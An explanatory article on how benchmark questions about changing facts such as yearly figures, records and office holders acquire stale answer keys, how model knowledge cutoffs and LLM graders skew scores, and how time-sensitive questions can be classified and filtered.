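# Time-sensitive facts in language model benchmarks: how questions about yearly figures go out of date, and how to date, refresh or filter them

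## Why some benchmark questions go out of date

A question-answering benchmark is a fixed list of questions with stored answers, called the answer key. Researchers put the questions to a language model and report the share of its replies that match the key as a score. Many benchmarks keep to short questions such as "What is the capital of California?", which *Towards Robust Evaluation* (Srivastava and Memon, 2024) calls factoid questions, meaning that they ask for a verifiable fact and can be answered in a phrase. A common scoring method, exact match, gives the point only when the reply and the key agree word for word, apart from small differences of form. Nobody looks the fact up again during scoring, so the score is accurate only if the key is still right on the day of the test.

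Most teams write a benchmark once, and other people then use it for years. TriviaQA, a set of 95,956 questions and answers from trivia enthusiasts, came out in 2017. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), which describes a new open-weight model, still reports a TriviaQA score of 83.30. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined five popular benchmarks released between 2017 and 2023 and found no systematic updates to any of them, although their yearly citations were rising. Two of the five, Natural Questions (real queries to Google's search engine) and TruthfulQA, each passed 1,000 citations in 2024 alone. Some of the citing papers may not have run the benchmarks, but researchers clearly have not abandoned these datasets.

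Jiang and colleagues give the example "What is the most populated country in the world?" The answer key in SelfAware, a 2023 benchmark, lists China. By 2025 the correct answer was India, but a model that answered "India" would be marked wrong. "China" is a stale answer, meaning one that was once correct but no longer is. The key lacks an as-of date, which is the date for which its author states the answer to be correct. An answer that includes one, such as "China, as of 2020", stays correct.

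A language model is also tied to a date, because developers train it on text from before some point in time and then release it. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) explain in *LLMLagBench* that major updates are rare after release, because retraining a large model is often impractical and training it on new material bit by bit can damage what it has already learned. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. Unless the model can search the web, it has little or no information about later events, though it may still output a guess.

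Models on sale at the same time can have knowledge cutoffs more than a year apart. Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1* (September 2026) gives a cutoff of June 2026 for that model and February 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model in the same catalogue. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation gives 30 April 2026. None of these dates marks exactly where a model's knowledge ends. Anthropic's dates are "reliable" cutoffs, the dates through which a model's knowledge is most extensive and dependable. Its help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of Haiku 4.5's training data, five months after the reliable cutoff.

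The text a model predicts best can be years older than the newest text in its training data. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and measured which month's text a model predicted best, which they called its effective cutoff. The RedPajama models' training data included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but the models predicted the 2019 text best. Web crawls contain many old copies of the same pages, and the usual methods of removing duplicates miss copies that differ slightly.

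### Four kinds of question

Whether a stored answer stays correct depends on how the question refers to time. For example, there are four ways to ask for a city's median house price or the number of goals a league's top scorer gets in a season.

| Kind of question | Median house price | Season's goal total |
|---|---|---|
| Undated | What is the median house price in Leeds? | How many goals does the league's top scorer have? |
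| Dated | What was the median house price in Leeds in 2024? | How many goals did the league's top scorer get in the 2023–24 season? |
| Standing record | What is the highest yearly median house price Leeds has ever had? | What is the most goals any player has scored in one season of the league? |
| Relative | What was the median house price in Leeds last year? | How many goals did the league's top scorer get last season? |

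The correct answer to an undated question is the current value. Suppose an author writes the Leeds question in 2024 and stores the latest figure, £230,000 (an invented number), as the answer. A year later the latest figure is £240,000, so the stored answer is wrong, even though the author made no mistake and the wording is the same. The goal question goes out of date faster, because its answer can change every weekend during the season and starts again from zero the next year.

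Even careful authors include undated questions because these are not ambiguous at the time of writing, according to *SituatedQA* (Zhang and Choi, 2021), a study of how answers depend on when and where someone asks. Everyone involved assumes the question is about the present, so the annotator gives the current answer. Annotators often reject questions that depend on place as unclear, because they do not agree on which place to assume. The usual checks for ambiguity therefore remove many questions that lack a place but keep the ones that lack a date.

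An undated question can also draw a stale answer from the model. *ViAdminShift* (2026) is a benchmark built around Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, which merged many local units into others. On one group of absorbed units, 12 of 16 models gave only the old answer in 89 to 100% of cases when the question had no date. Most of the models that had information about the reform gave the old answer by default, not because they lacked the new one, and would have appeared up to date if the question had named the reform. A wrong answer to an undated question is therefore weak evidence that the new fact was missing from the model's training data.

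A dated question states the period it covers, as in "What was the median house price in Leeds in 2024?" The answer key stays correct unless the statistical office later revises the figure. But a model whose training data end in 2023 cannot have learned the answer, and greater general ability would not make up for that.

*LLMLagBench* uses this property deliberately. Pęzik and colleagues collected 1,713 questions about events that nobody could have answered reliably before the news reports appeared, such as who was shot dead outside a New York hotel on December 4, 2024. The answers do not change, so a drop in a model's scores between one month's events and the next suggests where its training data end. On a scale from 0 to 2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 for events before February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. The middle score fits the earlier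 point about blurred cutoffs. The last score is harder to interpret, because the model declined to answer 95% of those questions, and developers sometimes train models to decline questions about anything after a declared date even when the training data extend further.

The most important distinction in this subject is between undated and dated questions. When a figure changes, the answer key to an undated question becomes false, and models with recent knowledge lose marks for giving the current figure. Looking up the new figure fixes the key until the figure changes again. The key to a dated question stays correct, but models that finished training too early lose marks. Correcting the key can't fix this, so the remedy has to be a different choice of questions or a different way of comparing models. Adding "in 2024" to the Leeds question therefore stops its key from going out of date but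 makes the score depend on when each model's training data end.

A **standing record** is an all-time best or total that holds until someone breaks it or an official body revises it. Zhang and Choi give the example "Who made the most three point shots in the NBA?" The answer was Reggie Miller in 2005 and Ray Allen in 2014. These questions are easy to overlook because they name no date and read like settled history. The season in which a player set a goal record is over and the total will not change, but it may not stay the highest. An author can plan checks for house prices and league tables, which change on a known schedule, but a goal record may last thirty years or be broken next May.

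In a city where house prices rise nearly every year, the highest yearly median is usually the latest one, so a question about the record goes out of date about as fast as an undated question about the median price. Wording alone therefore does not determine how long a stored answer stays correct.

A **relative question** identifies a period by its distance from the present, using phrases such as "last season", "last year" or "the previous champion". The answer key contains the answer for the season before the author wrote the question. One season later, the same words refer to a different set of matches, so the key goes out of date on a fixed schedule, even if the same person is top scorer again with a different total.

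To answer a question with relative wording, such as "last season", a model also needs some idea of what year it is. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking models for the current year directly and by giving them openings such as "In 2027 there" to see whether they continued in the past tense or in the present or future. In models trained to follow instructions, both methods gave a year within one year of the end of the training data. Telling the model a different date changed the year it stated in 94.6% of trials but changed the year implied by its verb tenses in only 1.7%. A model that reports the date correctly may therefore still use verb tenses that fit an earlier year. The study tested verb tense rather than sports results, so applying this finding to "last season" is an inference, but the results suggest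 that giving the date in the instructions does not fully solve the problem of relative wording.

Earlier answers are also harder for models to produce. When Zhang and Choi put the word "previously" in front of their questions, BART, a small model of that period working without documents, found the previous answer in 4.8% of cases, compared with 18.5% for the current one. Present models are far stronger, so their gap may differ in size. Earlier answers may still be harder for them when there is more text about the current holder of a title than about the previous one.

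### How common such questions are, and how fast their answers change

*SituatedQA* is an early measurement of how many questions depend on time or place, and it is still useful because of its size. Annotators judged about 9,000 questions for dependence on time and about 2,000 for dependence on place. The time questions came from four English-language datasets: Natural Questions, WebQuestions, TyDi-QA and MS MARCO. Annotators answered yes, maybe or no, and a question counted as dependent when at least two said yes. Roughly 30 to 40% of the more than 11,000 questions depended on time or place.

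That range is too high for an ordinary benchmark. In pilot tests Zhang and Choi had noticed that questions from Natural Questions were more often time-dependent when the answer sat in a table on the Wikipedia page, and they deliberately took more of those in order to have enough cases to study. The share of plain "yes" labels in each source shows how much this mattered:

| Source of the questions | Share that annotators marked as time-dependent |
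|---|---|
| Natural Questions, answer in a table | 41.6% |
| WebQuestions | 29.9% |
| TyDi-QA (English part) | 23.5% |
| MS MARCO | 13.6% |
| Natural Questions, answer in running text | 11.1% |

Without the extra table questions, the figure for Natural Questions is around 15%. The top row is probably the better guide for yearly figures, because Wikipedia and statistical offices often put house prices, populations and goal totals in tables. In a benchmark made up largely of such figures, the share should be at least about as high as in that row.

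Zhang and Choi asked crowd workers to write a short timeline for each time-dependent question, giving the current answer, the previous one, and the dates on which each began and ended. They then measured how long the previous answer had held. Some answers had lasted many years, but a large proportion had changed after about one year, as one would expect of facts tied to sports seasons, annual awards and yearly statistics. In one of the study's tests, 209 of 476 time-dependent questions (about 44%) had a different answer in February 2021 than in 2018.

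Besides coming from an enriched sample, these numbers cover only English questions that were answerable from Wikipedia and that people asked or wrote in the 2010s. Agreement among the annotators on time dependence was decent but not high (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give), partly because judging whether a fact has changed often requires knowing the subject. The one-year figure covers only questions whose answers change, so it doesn't measure how long a whole benchmark stays current.

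Zhang and Choi also found that in the most widely used version of Natural Questions, 5.1% of questions contain a year and 4.1% contain a word like "previously" or "last". People rarely specify a time when they type a question into a search engine, so benchmarks that draw on search queries contain many undated questions.

### WebQuestions and the closing of Freebase

The problem is older than today's language models. WebQuestions dates from 2013 and has 6,642 question-answer pairs. The questions were generated with Google's search-suggestion service, and the answers were tied to Freebase, a large public database of facts that ran from 2007 to 2015. Google's *Announcement* (2014) said that Freebase would stop accepting edits on 31 March 2015 and that its website and programming interfaces would close on 30 June 2015. It directed developers to Wikidata, a similar database with an active community.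 The last copy of Freebase stayed available for download, and Google describes it on the *Data Dumps* page as "substantially out of date".

Researchers kept using Freebase questions after the database closed. In 2016, when nobody could correct Freebase any more, another team annotated 4,737 of the questions with formal database queries and released them as WebQuestionsSP. In *Fine-tuned LLMs Know More, Hallucinate Less*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that benchmarks built on Freebase still dominated work on answering questions from databases. They could not fairly compare their system with GPT-3 because, by their account, the answers to most of the questions had changed.

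Xu and colleagues give no count to support "most", which is hard to reconcile with the 29.9% of WebQuestions that Zhang and Choi's annotators marked as time-dependent. This may be partly because many of the questions ask for lists, such as the books by an author, and Wikidata is much larger than Freebase was, so the listed answers can get longer even if the facts haven't changed. The annotators' figure is the safer estimate of how much of the benchmark depends on time, while Xu and colleagues describe how an answer key is affected when both the facts and their source change.

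Researchers rebuilt the benchmark on Wikidata as WikiWebQuestions. A program converted about 60% of the dataset, using existing tables that match Freebase entries to Wikidata entries, and one of the researchers converted the rest by hand. They dropped 9% of the questions, some because Wikidata lacked equivalent information, such as countries' trade partners. Each remaining question has a query that anyone can rerun to get the current answer.

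Some of the questions were unclear from the start. One, "who does Ronaldinho play for now in 2011?", contains both "now" and a specific year. Xu and colleagues removed the year, so the answer follows the live data and changes whenever Ronaldinho changes clubs. If they had removed "now" instead, the answer would have stayed fixed, and a model would have needed to know his club in 2011.

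## How stale answers and old training data distort scores

With a stale answer key, a model loses the point for giving the current answer and earns it for giving the old one. The table shows every combination for the undated Leeds question, with the same invented prices as before: £230,000 when the author wrote the question and £240,000 now.

| Model's reply | Key is current (£240,000) | Key is stale (£230,000) |
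|---|---|---|
| Current (£240,000) | Point | No point, although the reply is right |
| Stale (£230,000) | No point | Point, although the reply is wrong |
| Otherwise wrong (£310,000) | No point | No point |

A model's misleading rate is the share of time-sensitive questions on which it gives the current answer but gets no point. The rate leaves out points the model gets for outdated answers, and a person who rechecks only the failed replies won't find those answers.

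Real replies do not always fit the table. A yearly figure has a different stale value for nearly every past year. If the key holds the 2023 median and the current one is for 2025, a model that gives the 2024 figure is marked wrong, while a model that gives the older 2023 figure is marked right. A reply can also contain both the old answer and the new one. In *ViAdminShift*, the benchmark on Vietnam's merged provinces, Claude Fable 5.1 answered 70% of the undated questions about old addresses with the old province followed by a mention of the change. Strict scoring, which accepts only the new name on its own, gave it 2%, even though 86% of its replies mentioned the new province.

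Official revisions can also cause a mismatch between a model's reply and the answer key. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) cites a finding by Crane and colleagues that models return a mix of data versions for US GDP growth. A reply can therefore be an official figure and still differ from the key.

### How 60 stale keys can reverse a ranking

Suppose two models take a benchmark of 1,000 questions, 60 of which have stale keys. All the numbers in this example are invented.

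| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Points on the 940 questions with current keys | 658 | 686 |
| Points on the 60 questions with stale keys | 50 | 5 |
| Score | 70.8% | 69.1% |
| Points on the same 60 questions with a corrected key | 5 | 50 |
| Corrected score | 66.3% | 73.6% |

The newer model gets 28 more of the 940 sound questions right than the older model but matches 45 fewer of the stale keys, so it finishes 17 questions behind. With corrected keys, it gets 45 more of the stale questions right than the older model and finishes 73 ahead. The stale keys raised the older model's score by 4.5 percentage points and lowered the newer model's by the same amount.

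A benchmark ranks two models in the wrong order whenever the better one loses more on questions with stale answers than it gains on the rest. If both models kept the same success rates, about 39 stale answers in 1,000 would be enough to put the older model ahead, even though about 96% of the answer key would be correct.

When models score close together, a few wrong answer keys can decide which one comes first. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a benchmark that asks which meaning a word has in a sentence. Its errors come from mislabelling rather than from facts that changed, but the effect on scores is the same. Expert reviewers changed 211 labels and removed 56 items. On the corrected version, the best models score around 95%, and the top three model families are statistically indistinguishable.

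The invented example also assumes that the newer model nearly always gives the current answer. If it gave the old answer to 30 of the 60 questions instead of 5, it would score 71.6% and stay ahead of the older model. Its score would be higher because more of its answers were out of date. This is realistic because models often give old answers even when their training data cover the change.

### Why a model can give last year's figure

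If a model's training data end in June, a house price figure published that March has had three months to spread across the web, while the previous year's figure has had fifteen. Old news stories, property sites and copied tables may still show the earlier number. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025), a study of outdated medical knowledge, reports the same pattern for Cochrane's reviews of medical evidence, whose mentions in large collections of training text fall almost steadily from the earliest reviews to the latest.

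In *Dated Data*, Cheng and colleagues also traced how old text gets into new training data. They searched open training sets for near-copies of Wikipedia articles and matched each copy to the month whose version it most resembled. Although RedPajama includes a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in its training set were versions from before 2023. Most of these older versions came from general web crawls. A 2023 crawl can contain article versions from as far back as 2016, because other websites copy Wikipedia and don't update their copies.

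Filters meant to remove duplicates missed some copies. The team behind the Falcon models excluded every page on Wikipedia's domain, but copies on other sites stayed in. In C4, a widely used web dataset, a filter for repeated three-sentence passages missed two copies of a page that differed only in spacing.

*Dated Data* compares models trained on two versions of a dataset called the Pile. In the original, the dataset's creators deliberately included a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, and models trained on this version predict the March 2020 text best. Models trained on a version without the repeats predict older text best. The amount of text from each period therefore seems to matter more than the date of the newest copy.

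The models' predictions of New York Times articles, by contrast, became worse from early 2020, just when their training data ended. News articles usually don't change after publication, so there are no older versions for a model to learn from. Many yearly figures appear on pages that editors keep updating, where old copies are likely to be a bigger problem.

*Dated Data* measured how well models predict text, not whether they answer questions correctly, and the models it tested are now old. Van Adrichem and colleagues applied the method to five later models, including Llama 3.1-8B. These models' training data ran to December 2023, but the Wikipedia text they predicted best dated from September 2018 to November 2020. Across 13 models, the method's estimates differed from the end of the training data by an average of 2.71 years, which makes it a poor way to estimate a knowledge cutoff. A model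 that predicts 2019 text best may still have learned a great deal from 2023 text.

In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) collected 8,746 changes of office holder, such as a company getting a new chief executive. They asked four open models about each post with and without a date and compared the probabilities of the old and new names. For each model, they kept only the changes where the dated question made the newer name likely enough, which left 28% to 66% of the total. In 4.1% to 10.3% of the cases they kept, the model preferred the older name when the question had no date. Adding a short date prefix made the model prefer the newer name in 61% to 81% of these conflicts.

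The problem is much larger in *ViAdminShift*, where 14 of the 20 models found to have information about the reform gave the new province alone for at most 11% of undated questions. The newest Claude models did better, at 52% for Opus 5.5 and 51% for Sonnet 5.5. The two studies measured different things, so their percentages are not directly comparable. The Vietnamese change was also recent and replaced long-standing names, so the old names probably outnumbered the new ones by a much wider margin in the training text. Neither study counted the old and new facts in the models' training data to confirm this.

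Where the date appears also matters. When twelve models received today's date in the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's question) with step-by-step reasoning off, ten still gave only the old province in 68 to 100% of cases. An "as of" date in the question worked better, and with reasoning on, seven of eight models no longer gave the old province alone. Someone running a benchmark of undated questions therefore can't rely on a date in the system prompt to get current answers.

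A date in the question doesn't always affect a model's answer. In *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*, Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025) asked a small model, Mistral-7B, who was prime minister of Pakistan in 1992. It correctly named Nawaz Sharif, but gave the same name for 1970, 1995 and 2010. In a larger test, the researchers removed the year from questions based on old news reports. Six models still gave the expected answer to between 51 and 60% of the questions they had answered correctly with the year. Some of those questions have only one possible answer, with or without a year, but on others the model may have matched the key by giving the best-known name. Current models are stronger, so these percentages may no longer hold. A benchmark author can check whether a model uses the date by asking about the same figure in several years.

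### What models recall of dated economic figures

Much of this evidence concerns the names of people and places. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested numbers tied to a period, which are closer to house prices and goal totals. Its benchmark, FinDendro, has 2,226 US facts from 1999 to 2026, covering monthly economic statistics, month-end share prices for 50 large companies, and Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions. The answer key uses each figure as first published, so later revisions don't affect it.

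Each fact has four multiple-choice prompts. For US inflation in June 2023 they work as follows:

- The value prompt asks what inflation was and offers 3.0%, 3.4%, 3.2% and 2.8%.
- The recall prompt asks the model to recall the figure from memory. Each value appears twice, once with the claim "I know this value" and once as a guess.
- The prediction prompt asks the model to predict the figure. Each value appears once as an outcome the model already knows and once as a real prediction.
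- The dated prediction prompt adds "Assume that today is May 31, 2023" and otherwise stays the same.

A model could often do well by repeating the previous month's figure. Qian and colleagues therefore measured accuracy only on the numerical facts where this fails and on all the interest-rate decisions. They weighted the decisions so that always choosing "unchanged" would not help. This left 1,340 facts, on which guessing gives about 27% accuracy.

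| Model | Correct on the value prompt | Claimed to know the figure (recall) | Correct where it claimed not to know | Claimed prior knowledge: prediction → dated prediction | Correct: prediction → dated prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 61% | 39% → 1% | 76% → 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 48% | 37% → 46% | 44% → 43% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 34% | 33% → 4% | 43% → 44% |
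| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 29% | 63% → 0% | 41% → 41% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 30% | 63% → 53% | 31% → 35% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 31% | 68% → 45% | 38% → 41% |

The strongest model, GPT-5, often chose the correct figure while claiming not to know it. The gap was especially large for share prices, where it was right 59% of the time but claimed to know the figure in only 5% of cases. The small Qwen models claimed to know about 70% of the figures, but their accuracy was not far above chance. If a benchmark lets models decline to answer, its scores will partly reflect how readily each model declines. The multiple-choice format also makes this task easier than those in most benchmarks of yearly figures, because choosing among four values is easier than producing the number unaided.

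Qian and colleagues also estimated when each model's knowledge of these figures ends. They defined this as the last quarter in which the model's accuracy stayed above the midpoint between chance and its accuracy for 2015 to 2020. For GPT-5 this was the third quarter of 2024, which matches OpenAI's stated cutoff of September 2024. For Llama-3.3-70B it was the second quarter of 2021, ten quarters before its stated cutoff of December 2023.

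Pęzik and colleagues tested the same Llama model on news events and put its likely cutoff at October 2023. The two studies used different questions and thresholds, but a difference of more than two years is too large to ignore. A model can have fairly recent information about major news and much older information about monthly statistics. An author who wants to know how recent a model's knowledge of house prices is should therefore test it on house prices, rather than rely on the developer's stated date or a test based on news.

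A dated prediction prompt, such as telling two models to answer as if it were 2023, is a limited way to put them on equal terms. With that kind of instruction, GPT-5 almost stopped claiming prior knowledge, but its accuracy barely changed. It said it did not know Intel's closing price for January 2021, then "predicted" the exact figure, $55.51. The instruction changed how the model described its answers without removing the information behind them, so the scoring would still have to allow for different training cutoffs.

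Eliseev and Seleznev reached a similar conclusion with a different test. They gave models a set of economic figures, told them to use no other knowledge from after a cutoff date, and asked for an interest-rate forecast. They then moved the supposed current date to well after each model's release and left the figures and the cutoff date unchanged. A model that followed the instruction should have produced the same range of forecasts both times, but none of the models they tested did.

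### Why confidence does not reveal an outdated answer

In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues tested in May 2026 whether a model's uncertainty can be used to find its outdated answers. They used 3,511 questions about heads of government, sports coaches, chairs of organisations and company owners. They counted a fact as drifted if its answer at the model's cutoff differed from the answer in a copy of Wikidata from April 2026.

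They compared a probe with several checks based on confidence or consistency. The probe is a simple classifier whose input is the numbers a model computes internally as it begins its answer. They trained a separate probe for each of six models and tested it on facts left out of its training. They evaluated the probes and the other checks by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a check gives a randomly chosen drifted fact a higher score than a randomly chosen unchanged one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

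The probes scored between 0.80 and 0.93. The other checks, including methods that read the model's internal numbers for signs of truthfulness or uncertainty, averaged between 0.49 and 0.56. A model can therefore give an outdated answer with as much confidence as a current one. One common check, which flags the most uncertain fifth of answers, missed 55% of the answers that were already out of date at the model's cutoff.

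A model's answers can be more out of date than its training cutoff suggests. Llama-2, with a cutoff of September 2022, named Thomas Tuchel as the coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, although he had left before the cutoff. It also wrongly named Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024, but he was still governor at the cutoff.

A model can't learn about changes that happen after its training ends, so it is not obvious what the probe detects. It may partly pick up signs that a change was likely, such as a term of office nearing its end. Elbadry and colleagues tested a simpler version of that explanation by estimating the chance of a change from how often the post had changed hands before the cutoff and how much time had passed since. This estimate reached an AUROC of 0.71 on facts that had changed before, compared with 0.91 for the probe on the same questions. The probe therefore uses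 more than the average rate of change, but the study does not establish what else it uses.

The probe needs access to a model's internal numbers, which companies do not usually provide for their commercial models. The researchers tested it only on names, not yearly figures, and only on models with up to 9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. A fact's history of changes is a more useful signal for most benchmark authors, because it requires no access to the model and worked better than any of the confidence checks. For example, a house price index that changes every month needs checking even when the model's confidence is high.

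### Models that have memorized the key

A model may also give a stale answer because the benchmark's question and stored answer were in its training data. It may repeat that answer even when it has also learned the newer fact. It would then get a point for the old answer and lose it once somebody corrected the key. An evaluator can't tell from a single reply whether the model memorized the benchmark or just has outdated knowledge.

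There is good evidence that benchmark answers get into training data. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a search of very large collections of web text for benchmark questions. Most of the contaminated entries included both the question and the exact answer. Some benchmarks had taken their questions from the web, and other questions had spread through online quizzes, later benchmarks, or blogs and papers that quoted them as examples.

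There is also evidence that models memorize such material. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports tests on 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. One sign of memorization was that a model could reconstruct a wrong answer option, which it could not normally do from knowledge of the subject alone. On average across six models, the tests flagged 72.5% of the questions as memorized.

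Neither study examined stale answer keys, so the effect of those keys on scores is still an inference. To check for memorized stale answers, an author could ask a model for the current figure in the benchmark's exact words and then in new words. If the model gave the old value mainly in response to the original wording, memorization would be the likelier explanation.

### Grading models with old information

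Many evaluations use a second language model to decide whether a reply matches the answer key, because exact matching rejects correct answers that are worded differently. This grader also has a knowledge cutoff. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a survey of the practice, gives a hypothetical example in which a grader with old information prefers a reply based on the World Health Organization's 2020 guidelines to one based on newer guidelines.

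In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct answers in four question sets with wrong ones and told 13 grading models to judge replies against the new key. The graders often rejected replies that matched the key because it conflicted with their own information. The problem almost disappeared when the replacement agreed with what the grader itself would have answered. Detailed instructions, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning prompts did not solve it.

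The size of the error depended on the grader and on the replacement answer in the key. On FreshQA, a set of questions that includes changing facts, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 97.1% to 64.3% when the replacement was a random answer of the same general type, and from 98.0% to 89.6% when it was wrong but plausible. GPT-5's accuracy fell much less, from 97.6% to 95.1% with random replacements and from 100% to 99.7% with plausible ones.

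Lee and colleagues used false answers, not real updates, so their results are indirect evidence about outdated graders. A new yearly figure usually resembles the old one, so the plausible replacements are the closer comparison, and they suggest that the error is fairly small with a strong grader. The risk is greatest just after maintainers refresh a benchmark's answer key, because an old grader may then reject replies that match the new answers. When the answer is a single number, a short program can avoid this problem by extracting the figure from the reply and comparing it with the key.

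## Finding time-sensitive questions and filtering them out

Before anyone can repair a stale answer key, they have to find the questions whose answers can change. This takes four steps:

1. Write down what counts as a time-sensitive question.
2. Have a model classify every question.
3. Check a sample of the model's labels by hand.
4. Decide whether to remove, tag or keep each question.

It is tempting to skip the first step, but published definitions differ so much that the same question can get opposite labels.

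### Defining the criterion

*A Dataset for Answering Time-Sensitive Questions* (2021) defines a question as time-sensitive if it contains a time expression such as "in 2007" and changing that expression would change the answer. By this definition, "What was the median house price in Leeds in 2024?" is time-sensitive, but the same question without the year is not. Srivastava and Memon use the term for questions with or without a time expression. Their examples are "How old is Barack Obama?", whose answer changes every year, and "Who won the Oscars for the best actor in 2016?", whose answer is settled.

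In their audit, Jiang and colleagues used a better test for finding stale answers. The question must have a verifiable answer that will change, whether or not the question mentions a date.

A rule based on wording can mark the wrong question as time-sensitive. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026), a study of translated benchmarks, used GPT-5.2 to label exam and quiz questions. The model was instructed to mark a question as time-sensitive if it contained an explicit time reference or words about change, such as "currently" or "has increased", even if the fact might still be true. This rule would mark the dated Leeds question but miss the undated one, which contains no time reference but has the answer that goes out of date.

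The count also depends heavily on the rule used. For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) had 200 annotators review 2,850 MMLU questions, 50 from each of the 57 subjects. The annotators tagged a question as time-sensitive if the correct answer might change, for example because it depended on current political leaders or economic statistics. At least three people reviewed each question, and a tag counted if half or more of them applied it. Only 2.4% of the questions, about 68, got the tag, and none of those were in science, technology or mathematics.

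With the wording rule, GPT-5.2 marked 32 of 217 questions (15%) in a smaller selection from the same set. For the annotators' rule to give that many, nearly half of the 68 tagged questions would have to be in this selection, which contains less than 8% of the whole set. Most of this sixfold difference probably comes from the wording rule being broader. The selection also has more social science and humanities questions, which are more often time-sensitive, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

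Neither number is a good guide to a benchmark of yearly figures, because exam questions mostly test settled knowledge. The 2.4% is also far below the share Zhang and Choi's annotators found in search queries.

Standing records need a separate rule because people disagree about how long a fact must last to count as permanent. Under the guidelines for *KNVQA* (2023), a benchmark of questions about images, annotators answer "yes" if a value changes over decades, as with the player who has scored the most World Cup goals "so far". They answer "no" if it does not, as with the world's tallest mountain. The guidelines also count any relative question, with words such as "this year" or "last time", as changing.

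For a benchmark that people may use for ten years, the KNVQA rule is a sensible default. An author could make it more precise by asking whether an ordinary event, such as another season or another year of sales, could change the answer. A goal record would then count as time-sensitive no matter how old it was.

### A yes-or-no classifier

The best-documented tool for the second step is EG-E5, a small classifier that separates "evergreen" questions, whose answers stay the same, from "mutable" ones, whose answers change. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) built it from the multilingual text model E5-Large and describe it in *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* It works in Russian, English, French, German, Hebrew, Arabic and Chinese.

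The training data began as real questions to an AI chat assistant, and trained linguists labelled these questions by hand. Most were mutable, so the researchers added 1,449 generated questions, also checked by linguists, to balance the two classes. The final set has 4,757 questions, with 3,487 for training and 1,270 for testing. GPT-4.1 translated them from Russian into English and then from English into the other languages.

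Pletenev and colleagues compared EG-E5 with 12 general-purpose language models, each given ten worked examples. They scored the labels by weighted F1, which accounts for both missed and wrongly assigned labels and equals 1 when every label is correct.

| Classifier | Weighted F1, average of seven languages |
|---|---|
| EG-E5 | 0.906 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.875 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.874 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.807 |
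| Random guessing | 0.637 |

EG-E5 did about equally well in every language, from 0.897 in Chinese to 0.913 in English. It did less well on FreshQA, a question set from another source, where it averaged 0.848 across languages and scored 0.872 in English. The researchers used FreshQA to choose among versions of the classifier, so even these scores may be slightly too high, but they are still a better guide than 0.906 to how it would do on somebody else's benchmark.

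The comparison may also be a little unfair to the general-purpose models. The linguists treated most facts as settled if they had stayed the same for 20 to 30 years, and used common sense in unclear cases. The models' instructions described a mutable question as one whose answer typically changes within "several years or less", and an immutable one as one whose answer almost never changes. A record that is broken every 15 years fits neither description. None of the models was newer than GPT-4.1, so a current model given a clearer definition might well match the classifier.

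A model's uncertainty about its answer is a much weaker signal. On 400 test questions, two standard measures of uncertainty had correlations of only 0.17 to 0.35 with the linguists' labels, so it is better to ask a model directly whether the answer can change.

The 20-to-30-year rule is convenient for lakes and mountains but risky for sports records, because a goal record from 1990 would count as settled. The linguists' examples show how much the labels depend on judgement. They labelled "Which country has the longest railway?" as mutable and "Name the largest lakes on our planet" as evergreen. Both ask for a superlative, but the railway answer is more likely to change because countries still build railways.

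### Twelve classes instead of two

A yes-or-no label puts share prices and census figures in the same class, although share prices change much more often. *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) introduced RecencyQA, which sorts 4,031 questions into 12 classes by how soon the answer is likely to change: within an hour, a few hours, a day, a few days, a week, a few weeks, a month, a few months, a year or a few years, after many years, and never.

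A further label records whether an answer's rate of change varies. The answer to "Who is leading the Olympic medal table?" changes many times a day during the Games and not at all between them. Piryani and colleagues call such questions non-stationary, and 1,121 of the 4,031 questions have this label. The other 2,910 are stationary, meaning their answers change at a roughly constant rate.

Llama 3.3 70B classified each question 13 times, and the most frequent class became the main label. Three other models voted on whether the rate varied, but a question counted as non-stationary whenever Llama had given more than one class, even if the three models had voted otherwise. This rule treats inconsistent labels as evidence that the rate varies, but a model may give both "a year" and "a few years" because it lacks information about how often a statistic comes out.

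Six graduate students checked 240 of the questions, with three students labelling each one. They saw each question with a short description of the situation in which somebody was asking it. Their majority label matched the dataset's class exactly in 76% of cases and was within one class in 81%, so about four in five disagreements were more than one class apart. The students agreed with the dataset 78% of the time on whether the rate varied.

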